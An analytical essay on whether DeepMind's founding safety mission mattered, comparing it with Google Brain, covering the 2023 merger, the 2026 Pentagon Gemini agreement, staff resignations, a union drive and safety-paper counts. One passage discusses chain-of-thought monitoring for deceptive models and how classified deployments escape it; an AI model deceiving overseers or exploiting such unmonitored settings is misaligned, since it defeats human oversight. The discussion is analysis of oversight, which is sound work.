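The founders later sought more than a board, and in May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had explored several ideas for greater independence, including a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Their reason, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), was that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Unlike an ordinary subsidiary, which answers to its owner, a non-profit answers to its stated purpose, so its directors can refuse a request that conflicts with that purpose even if refusing costs money.

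According to the Journal, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Seven years earlier, Tallinn had understood Google to be promising a neutral board.

The Journal attributed both the plan and the call to unnamed people familiar with them. The account of the call is probably more reliable, because a company-wide announcement has many witnesses whose memories a reporter can compare. Few people would have known what the founders asked for in private, or why Google refused. Google probably did not want to fund research that it could not direct.

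DeepMind's negotiations for independence don't by themselves prove that it was worried about safety, since founders often want independence for ordinary reasons, such as control over their budget. The proposed non-profit structure suggests that money wasn't the founders' main motive, because they would have had more to gain financially from a spin-off in which they owned shares. But Google had already bought their company by then, and a non-profit would have left them in charge of the research. Concern about the dangers of AI and a wish to run their own laboratory would have led them to much the same proposal.

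DeepMind also had less to bargain with after the sale. In 2014 it could choose between buyers, but by 2021 it depended on Google for money and computing power, and its main leverage was that its researchers might leave. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for the ethics board, announced in December 2019 that he was moving to a policy job at Google.

Legal independence might not have been enough. OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. A DeepMind that still needed Google's computers could have faced similar pressure whatever its legal form. But its directors would at least have had the right to refuse, and Google would have had to overrule them in public or cut off DeepMind's funding.

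### What Brain's staff asked for

No one at Brain appears to have sought a separate legal structure or an outside board with power over its research. Brain staff who challenged Google made narrower demands. Timnit Gebru asked for a more open review process, while Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas wanted fewer restrictions on their chatbot.

Brain's lack of a safety mission is one explanation, but its origins are probably at least as important. Brain grew up inside Google, so its leaders never had a sale in which to set conditions, and its researchers were ordinary employees who reported to Google managers. DeepMind's founders had run their own business and could ask for special treatment when they sold it. A start-up unconcerned with safety could also have used a sale to protect its independence, but it would have had little reason to ask for a board to consider the dangers of AI.

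Gebru's demand was also more practical in that she asked for a rule that would have applied to the next paper a manager wanted to block. The ethics board was supposed to deal with dangers that might be decades away, so Google could more easily promise it and leave it undefined.

### A lasting team without a veto

The safety team is the strongest evidence that the mission produced a lasting commitment. It survived the departures of Leike and Suleyman and the merger with Brain. It also became more involved in Google's products. Shah and Farquhar explained that the team used to avoid the current priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, because working on them took a lot of effort and they seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now works closely with Gemini's developers because it expects today's models to resemble the ones that could greatly speed up AI research. Legg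 proposed a similar shift in 2009.

The team also did much of the early work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for assessing severe risks from the company's most powerful models. Shah and Farquhar believe the framework led Google to start preparing safeguards well before it needed them. They are judging their own work, but that work included helping to develop company rules as well as publishing papers.

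However, this kind of influence depends on the company's agreement. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Wiblin in December 2025 that deciding what safety research to do was less of a challenge than putting it into practice amid a frontier AI company's competing demands. A board with a veto could have settled some of those conflicts in the team's favour. Neither DeepMind's safety team nor its ethics board is publicly known to have stopped Google from doing something it wanted to do before the merger.

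The founders' attempts to bind Google therefore achieved much less than their hiring did. Google was willing to pay for safety research, which was cheap and good for its reputation, but by the Journal's account it kept control over how DeepMind's technology would be used. Without independent governance, DeepMind's position came to depend heavily on Hassabis's standing inside the company. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He may still have a great deal of influence, but it does not pass to his successor the way a board's veto would pass to new members.

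## The 2023 merger and what followed

Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both staffs. The merger is therefore a rough before-and-after test of DeepMind's founding safety mission. If the mission was strong, it should have spread once DeepMind's leaders had authority over Brain's researchers and Google's main AI models. Safety research should have grown, and the laboratory should have resisted when Google wanted to use its technology in ways the founders had ruled out.

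This test is unreliable because much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT had come out less than five months earlier, and Google was hurrying to catch up. Shane Legg had always expected safety to matter more as AGI came closer, so DeepMind might have expanded its safety work after 2023 even without Brain. The merger put Brain under DeepMind's leaders, but it also tied DeepMind more closely to Google's business, which could have influenced DeepMind in turn.

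### The reasons Google gave

Sundar Pichai mainly wanted the merger to speed up Google's AI work. In a message that Google published, he told employees that one team backed by the company's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". He added that it would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", but did not explain how. In a similar message, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis wrote that building more general AI safely meant solving some of the hardest problems of the time, and that this required greater speed and simpler decisions.

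Neither man announced a new safeguard. Hassabis set up a scientific board to oversee the progress and direction of research, with Legg helping to choose its members, but it was no substitute for the neutral ethics board that Jaan Tallinn understood Google to have promised in 2014.

The merger put the people from Brain who built models under Hassabis, but for the first year Google's responsible AI researchers stayed in Google Research under James Manyika. "Responsible AI" is Google's usual name for its ethics work. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and helped lead the company's most important AI projects, starting with the models that became Gemini.

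Alphabet had started to integrate DeepMind more closely before the merger. According to Fortune (2023), the company said in February 2023 that it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of in "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact. The merger therefore can't be the only cause if Google DeepMind later behaved more like a product division.

### Where the responsibility teams went

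Google has repeatedly moved the people who check its AI for harm:

| Date | Team | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Responsible Innovation, which reviewed projects against the AI Principles | Google broke it up |
| By April 2024 | Other responsibility teams | Moved to the central Trust and Safety team |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI | Moved from Google Research to Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | AI responsibility, about 90 people | Moved from Google DeepMind to global affairs |

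In Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai explained the April 2024 changes. He wanted the Responsible AI teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled", and said Google was investing more in testing within Trust and Safety. The teams Google had recently moved to Trust and Safety may have included what was left of Responsible Innovation. Mobile World Live reported that Google also moved the Gemini chatbot team into Google DeepMind. Hassabis was now responsible for building the models, turning them into an app and studying the harm they might do. On paper, he had far more control over the safety of Google's products than when he ran only DeepMind.

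Google reversed part of this in early September 2026, a month after Hassabis gave up day-to-day control. It moved about 90 people to global affairs, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). That division handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, said the team's work included testing for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Some members feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and would no longer know which questions to ask. A few were alarmed enough to request transfers to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused.

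The company replied that many of its teams worked on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models. A larger group might have more influence. Distance from developers can also help, since testers have a reason to go easy on a model if their boss needs to release it. But people who lobby governments for Google would not welcome a report that one of its products was dangerous. Pichai's 2024 argument that responsibility teams work better close to the models also counts against the move, and Google did not explain in its statement what had changed.

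The press reports did not mention Rohin Shah's AGI safety team, which had kept growing after the merger and helped write the Frontier Safety Framework. The merger may have contributed to the team's growth by bringing it closer to Gemini, although interest in AI safety was also growing outside Google.

Google did less well at documentation, publishing the model cards for some Gemini models late. Writing a card costs very little compared with training a model, so a company that took safety more seriously after the merger should have found it easy to publish them on time.

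### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google's 2018 AI Principles had ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind staff, roughly 5% of the laboratory, had already signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

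The 2026 agreement reportedly included a statement that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, and it required the company to help adjust the AI's safety settings at the government's request. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words". The word "lawful" also protects people less than it may seem to, because most surveillance law predates AI that can sort through huge collections of personal data.

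More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan. Objections also came from outside DeepMind. Business Today (2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Google's Android system, resigned and sent colleagues a note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass".

Hassabis had defended military work in his interview with TIME, saying that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. He thought Google's principles had not really changed, because they had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks. This test is reasonable for a project whose uses are known, but it is much harder to apply to a contract that covers every lawful use, because Google may never learn what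 the military did with Gemini.

Other companies' choices show that a founding concern for safety does little to predict how a company will deal with the military. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, which Dario Amodei had once considered about as focused on safety as DeepMind, signed a deal similar to Google's. Anthropic's leaders could refuse on behalf of their own company, whereas Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai. Google's deal is therefore stronger evidence of what DeepMind's leaders could prevent than of what they wanted.

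### Alex Turner's resignation

Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind's AI safety team in June 2026, after more than two years there, and said the Pentagon agreement prompted him to leave. Most of what is known about his campaign against the agreement comes from his own account, and he admits that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

Turner says he began in February by posting his objections in an internal discussion channel. He then collected about 250 signatures for a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed certain red lines. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and losing him would have hurt Google badly. Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind itself had signed the same pledge.

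During his holidays, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with two rules for government contracts. Google would require human control over each use of force, with an exception for systems that defend against incoming weapons. It would also forbid using its AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. Seven senior employees, chosen by Google's chief scientist, would review defence contracts and give advice. They would have no veto, but Google would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report if it had overruled them. Turner hoped this would at least make it awkward to ignore them.

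Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the review body, but says Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He says he never received their assessment. Google signed the agreement later that month.

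According to Turner, Dean was the only prominent person he approached who took visible action. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The two laboratories' missions would suggest the opposite, since Dean co-founded Brain, while Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind. But Hassabis may have objected in private, and Turner knew of one senior person, whom he did not name, who worked hard to stop the deal. Turner also infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but this inference is weak because such a threat could have failed.

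Google did sometimes turn down military work. Turner cites a press report that in February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100m Pentagon competition on drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. The review could work in this case because the technology's purpose was obvious from the start.

Turner also thought the agreement could undermine technical safety research. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It isn't always accurate, but people can read it for signs that a model is trying to deceive them. Google discusses this kind of monitoring in its Frontier Safety Framework. However, Google's staff can't monitor a model on a classified network, because those networks are cut off from the company's own. Unless the military hired and trained its own monitors, which Turner accepts it could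 do, a deceptive model would be less likely to be caught in a place where it could do a great deal of damage. Even with those monitors, the safeguard would depend on a customer instead of the researchers who designed it.

Turner's disagreement with Hassabis went beyond this contract. Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, that DeepMind's failed bid for autonomy had changed his approach. He had come to think that a governance board would probably fail in a crisis, and that nobody could set the right limits years in advance. He thought it was better to earn Google's trust and help decide safety questions from the inside. Turner replied that an insider faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with friends and shares in the company to lose. The Pentagon agreement supports Turner's view, because Hassabis was still running the laboratory when Google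 signed it and the critics got no binding limits. Still, Hassabis may have prevented something worse that outsiders never heard about.

Google treated Turner far more gently than it had treated Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. He left by choice, after months of advocacy that he says the company largely ignored. He criticised a possible contract in front of colleagues, organised a petition and wrote to his laboratory's chief executive, and he reports no punishment. Kirsch criticised the agreement in public and was still working there months later. But Turner was also more cautious than the earlier critics. He says he did not speak to journalists during his campaign, whereas Gebru had encouraged colleagues to think about outside pressure and Mitchell had moved files out of the company. Google's tolerance did not give Turner more influence than Gebru, who published her paper despite losing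 her job. He got none of his proposals into the contract.

A dispute in London was less quiet than Turner's departure and looks more like Gebru's. An AI engineer at the merged laboratory handed out flyers accusing Google of providing military AI to forces committing genocide, and urged colleagues to join a union. He has brought a legal claim for unfair dismissal. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google concluded after meetings between the engineer and a manager that he had resigned, which he denies. Google DeepMind disputes his account.

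### Hassabis steps back and Dean leaves

On 5 August 2026, Pichai announced that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, would run it as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, and Google would be a founding investor. Google published the messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. A spokesperson said Hassabis's and Dean's moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

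Hassabis said he wanted time to think about the big picture and influence how AGI turned out. He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that came out of DeepMind. These reasons are plausible, but the laboratory was also in trouble. Its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates, and well-known researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that Hassabis had seemed absent from the Gemini work, but Google disputed this.

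Three DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan anonymously saw the change as part of a gradual shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The laboratory no longer had its own chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu worked in Mountain View. Google denied the shift, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research.

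Google's denial is partly convincing. Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind, so he was not an outsider, and a change of title need not change how a laboratory makes decisions. But the laboratory had only its parent company's promise of autonomy, which protects less than a rule the parent can't change. Within weeks, Google moved the responsibility team to global affairs over its members' objections.

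Hassabis still worried about the dangers of AI. In September he voiced support for Amodei's call to slow its development, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. A month earlier, Pichai had told the laboratory's staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". By then Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind, though he could advise it to slow down.

### The lifetime clause and the union

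Two more DeepMind employees resigned over military work in autumn 2026. Kirsch left in October. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had also resigned, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. Kirsch published a similar clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had raised it with the company in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September, and that nothing had changed.

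Other British employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. It may not be enforceable in the most important cases, because British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure about matters such as crimes or dangers to health. But a general warning about AI might not qualify, and few people want to test the law against Google. One employee told the Washington Post that if the company could not enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

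On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. In NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, a spokesperson said that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and had removed the lifelong restriction from new employees' contracts. Existing contracts did not change, so employees who had signed them still depended on the executive's word.

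If DeepMind's contracts before 2023 contained similar terms, those terms may help explain why it had no public dispute like Gebru's. Kirsch signed his agreement after the merger, so his case does not show whether the earlier contracts contained them.

Some of the London staff launched a bid for a union in May 2026, which Nolan traced to anger over the 2025 change to the AI Principles. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarised a WIRED report, a union official accused managers of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it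 had acted in good faith and listened to both staff who wanted a union and staff who did not.

By 1 December a union vote was expected soon. The union would cover about 1,000 staff according to Bot Mutiny, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. The organisers told Steinhorn they wanted the right to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons, especially technology that would let armies automate killing. This is a smaller demand than the founders' plan for a separate legal structure, because Google could give the work to someone else, but refusals might still slow a project that depended on a few specialists. Even if the union wins the vote, it will have to persuade Google to accept such a right.

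## How far Google Brain works as a control group

Brain stopped being a useful comparator for DeepMind when the two merged in 2023. The comparison therefore covers only 2014 to 2023, and its value depends on how good a comparator Brain was in those years.

### What a valid control needs

Brain lacked a safety mission, but it can stand in for a DeepMind without one only if other conditions also hold. DeepMind must have had no effect on Brain's safety research. The two laboratories must have attracted similar people and been alike in size, subject and anything else that affects how much safety research a laboratory does. The comparison must also count safety research the same way at both.

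No real pair of laboratories meets all these conditions, but a flawed control can still be useful if one can tell which way each flaw pushes the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind publishes 10 safety papers and Brain publishes 6, so Google gets 16 in all:

| Assumption | Papers the mission added at DeepMind | Papers Google gained by owning DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain is a perfect control | 10 − 6 = 4 | 16 − 6 = 10 |
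| DeepMind's influence caused 2 of Brain's papers | 10 − 4 = 6 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| In addition, 3 of DeepMind's papers would otherwise have come from Brain | 6 | 16 − 7 = 9 |
| In addition, 3 of DeepMind's papers would otherwise have come from universities | 6 | 12 |

If Brain wrote 2 of its papers only because of DeepMind, it would have written 4 on its own, and the mission's effect at DeepMind would be 6 additional papers rather than 4. This kind of spillover hides part of the mission's effect because it raises Brain's total as well as DeepMind's.

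Now suppose DeepMind's researchers would have written 3 of its papers elsewhere. The answer to the question about DeepMind stays at 6. The laboratory got some of those papers by attracting people who already wanted to write them, but that is one of the effects of a mission. The answer to the question about Google changes if those researchers would have worked at Brain, because Google without DeepMind would then have had 7 safety papers instead of 4. If they would have stayed at universities, Google still gained 12 papers, though 3 of them would have appeared anyway from another employer.

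Lab size can matter more than any of this. If DeepMind had 500 researchers and Brain had 300, each would have written 2 safety papers per 100 researchers, and the simple comparison would show no effect.

### Influence in both directions

DeepMind had little safety research for Brain to copy before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an overview of spending and staffing on the dangers of superintelligent machines, put DeepMind's technical safety group at three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. Most had only just joined, so there were probably one or two in June. The estimate relies on anecdotes about hiring, but only a large error would mean that DeepMind had much safety research to copy. People who worked at DeepMind, or soon would, commented on a draft of "Concrete Problems", a much smaller contribution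 than supplying the idea for it.

Both laboratories may instead have responded to the same outside events. The overview traces the field's rapid growth to the publication of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Spending on AI safety rose from about $1.75m that year to about $6.6m in 2016. Dario Amodei had read Bostrom, and DeepMind recruited from Bostrom's institute. A common cause weakens the comparison less than spillover does, because the book would have reached DeepMind even if DeepMind had had no safety mission.

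The clearest influence ran from Brain to DeepMind. In February 2017 *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* called for more researchers to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda. Nine months later DeepMind published its gridworlds, which turned several of the problems into tests. If DeepMind would have built them even without a safety mission, the comparison overstates the mission's effect. But Brain had the same agenda available and no team there continued it, so the mission probably helps explain why DeepMind did.

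DeepMind may also have reduced Brain's safety research indirectly. Google's purchase of DeepMind may have prompted the founding of OpenAI, which hired Amodei and later Chris Olah. Without DeepMind, Google might have kept them both. Suppose, in the invented example, that they would have written 2 more papers at Brain. Those papers would cancel out the 2 that DeepMind's influence caused, and the mission's estimated effect would return to 4. Nobody has measured either influence, and correcting for only one could make the estimate worse.

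### People who brought their concern with them

Safety researchers changed employers so often that their papers are hard to attribute to any one laboratory. AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in the field, lists Amodei under Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic. Olah worked at the same three places, and Jan Leike and Neel Nanda also moved between leading laboratories.

People who moved tended to keep their subject, as Olah did with interpretability. Leike was already writing theory that safety researchers valued before he joined DeepMind. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, a review of 2016 research for donors, credits him with leading a paper at the Australian National University on how rational agents can reason about one another. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind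 and OpenAI. It adds that these moves greatly increased spending, because companies pay more, but may have had a smaller effect on how much research they did.

Catherine Olsson's career is a partial exception to what looks like selection. She moved from OpenAI to Brain and described both in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *PhD or programming?* She had joined OpenAI as a software engineer partly for the pay and prestige, but some of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she preferred an employer that had the good of humanity in mind. Once there, she was struck by how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, and this encouraged her to steer her career towards it. OpenAI's mission therefore seems to have strengthened her concern, and Brain then benefited from it. Some of Brain's safety work may owe something to OpenAI's mission, even if it owes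 nothing to DeepMind's.

At Brain, Olsson joined Ian Goodfellow's team, which worked on adversarial examples. She thought it very unlikely that anyone would attack a real system by slightly changing every pixel of a picture. She valued the problem as practice because it showed that networks do not learn the concepts people expect them to, and future powerful systems might have the same fault. So by 2018, someone at Brain could study adversarial examples for the sake of safety, although Goodfellow had first treated them as a puzzle, and the laboratory did not have to share her reason.

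Brain lost Amodei and Olah, and DeepMind lost Leike. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* still lists Victoria Krakovna, who joined in 2016, among Google DeepMind's safety researchers. A handful of careers is too few to show whether one laboratory kept its safety researchers better than the other.

### One owner, different subjects

Having the same owner both strengthens and weakens the comparison. If DeepMind and Brain had belonged to different companies, any difference between them might have arisen because one owner was richer or more cautious. But Google funded both, its executives could overrule both, and a central team reviewed technology meant for its products. This makes the two records more alike than those of independent laboratories would be.

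Brain and DeepMind both kept their chatbots private, but their leaders may have had no choice, because Google could overrule them. DeepMind's mission could have mattered a great deal to its leaders without affecting what Google released. The comparison can therefore show only what a safety mission achieves inside a company that can override it. It is more informative about research topics, which the laboratories mostly chose for themselves, than about products.

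Those topics differed partly because the laboratories worked on different kinds of AI. DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out that some of their safety problems make sense only in that field. A speech recogniser that only returns text has few ways to cause harm directly. Researchers who train agents every day are more likely to notice side effects and reward hacking, whatever their employer's mission. Olsson similarly described DeepMind and OpenAI as focused on general-purpose agents and Brain as covering a wider range of tasks, such as translation.

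The subjects Brain studied had safety problems of their own. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers that gave a need for safe AI as a motive, and sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which often cause problems for classifiers, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that modify themselves or resist correction. The review lists the sanity checks for saliency maps that Been Kim co-wrote at Brain among the influential papers on monitoring AI systems. A laboratory's subject may therefore affect which kind of safety research it does more than how much it does.

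A deeper problem is that Brain lacked two things DeepMind had: the aim of building AGI and a concern about its dangers. DeepMind's interest in general agents came from its aim of building AGI, and a laboratory that shared this aim but not the concern would probably have studied them too. It might then have run into side effects and reward hacking by accident and written papers about them. Such a laboratory would have been a better control, because comparing DeepMind with Brain can't separate the effects of wanting AGI from those of fearing it.

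### Counting safety papers

The available published counts cannot replace the invented numbers because none of them covers both laboratories before 2023 and applies the same standard to both.

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. For 2016 to 2020, its curators aimed to collect every formal paper from 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety, and found about 360. The 17 include DeepMind but not Brain. The curators excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they had not been concerned about transformative AI.

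This rule requires judging motives, and a laboratory's reputation can influence that judgement. One researcher complained in the comments that the curators had included a paper called AugMix but left out another from the same year, with the same lead author and four times as many citations. He said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He also thought the database should include the early papers on adversarial examples by Christian Szegedy and Goodfellow. The curators conceded that their method could favour certain organisations, but said that under a consistent rule they would remove most of the similar DeepMind papers instead of adding the others.

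If the complaint is right, the comparison is circular. If curators are more willing to count a paper as safety research when it comes from a laboratory with a safety mission, they will credit DeepMind with more safety research than Brain even if the two do identical work. The database's totals can't correct for this. It contains 92 technical safety papers from 2019, of which 73 came from the listed organisations, and 82 from 2020, of which 50 did. Brain's papers must therefore be among the other 19 and 32, except for any it wrote with a listed organisation. But the curators did not search thoroughly outside their list, so these numbers don't show that Brain did little safety research.

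*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader count, but it combines Google with DeepMind, so it can't show how the two differ. The researchers started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy", then had a language model check the results, which left 1,178 papers. Their definition does not depend on motives, so it treats ethics and technical safety alike.

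*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, under its old and new names, but not Brain. Here is how the main counts treat the two laboratories:

| Count | Period | What it includes | DeepMind | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | End of 2016 | People working explicitly on risks from superintelligence | 3 to 4 full-time researchers | 0.5 to 1.5, possibly together with OpenAI |
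| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | 2016–2020 | Papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI | One of the 17 organisations | Not one of the 17 |
| *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | January 2022 to July 2024 | Technical safety papers | Included | Not included |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | Papers on the safety or reliability of generative AI | Combined with Google | Combined with DeepMind |

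The staff estimate for 2016 is the only one that gives a separate figure for Brain, and DeepMind's figure is at least twice as high. The estimate leaves out people who studied transparency or verification for reasons other than safety, so much of Brain's interpretability research would not count. The more recent *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify papers by their titles, but it relied on an index of DeepMind's publications that begins in 2023, too late for this comparison.

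Rules for sharing credit can also change the result. Strauss and colleagues divide credit for each paper among its authors' employers. "Concrete Problems" had six authors, three of them at Brain, and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences had six, three of them at DeepMind, so each laboratory would get half a paper. If the laboratory that led the work gets all the credit, Brain gets one paper and DeepMind gets none, because OpenAI led the work on preferences. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* discusses "Safely Interruptible Agents" under the Future of Humanity Institute, although Laurent Orseau, one of the paper's two authors, worked at DeepMind.

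The count would be fairer if several researchers classified both laboratories' papers from before the merger, with the names of authors and employers removed. It would still measure only published work. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping more results from competitors. Google DeepMind's safety team was growing quickly at the time.

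### Facebook and Microsoft as comparators

Facebook and Microsoft are a useful check on Brain because Google owned neither. Facebook AI Research and Microsoft's researchers also worked without a founding safety mission like DeepMind's. If DeepMind differed from them in the same way it differed from Brain, Google's management would be a less likely explanation for the difference. However, both companies had dealings with laboratories concerned about safety. Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind, and Microsoft built products on OpenAI's technology.

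Facebook and Microsoft both contributed to research that bears on safety. The 2013 paper on adversarial examples had an author who worked at Facebook. Strauss and colleagues name Microsoft's research on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as one of the few notable corporate examples of research on AI already in use. Like Brain's record, these examples show that a company can do such research without a founding safety mission.

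The paper counts are less helpful. After dividing credit among authors, Strauss and colleagues counted 969 papers on generative AI from Google and DeepMind, 369 from Microsoft and 64 from Meta, Facebook's parent company. These totals include papers of every kind, and Meta's is too low because the team did not collect papers from Meta's website. Across the five companies, about 16% of the papers concerned safety or reliability. At that rate, Google and DeepMind would have about 155 such papers and Microsoft about 59, and the gap would be due entirely to the size of their research programmes.

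Citation counts fit somewhat better with the idea that missions matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and the combined Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, and all three have said they are concerned about the safety of advanced AI. But Google DeepMind's total includes Brain's papers, and its generative AI research attracted many citations in general.

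Strauss and colleagues found that corporate researchers increasingly concentrated on testing models and aligning them with people's intentions before release, and paid less attention to bias. Brain's early lead in fairness research evidently did not set a lasting pattern for the industry. The finding covers the five companies together, so it doesn't prove that each of them cut back. If most did, competition to sell AI products would explain the decline better than any one laboratory's mission.

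Strauss and his colleagues also blame commercial incentives, along with a philosophy of existential risk that they think spread through corporate research and then into universities. If they are right, ideas like those of DeepMind's founders could have influenced Facebook and Microsoft as well as Brain, so no large AI company would be a clean control.
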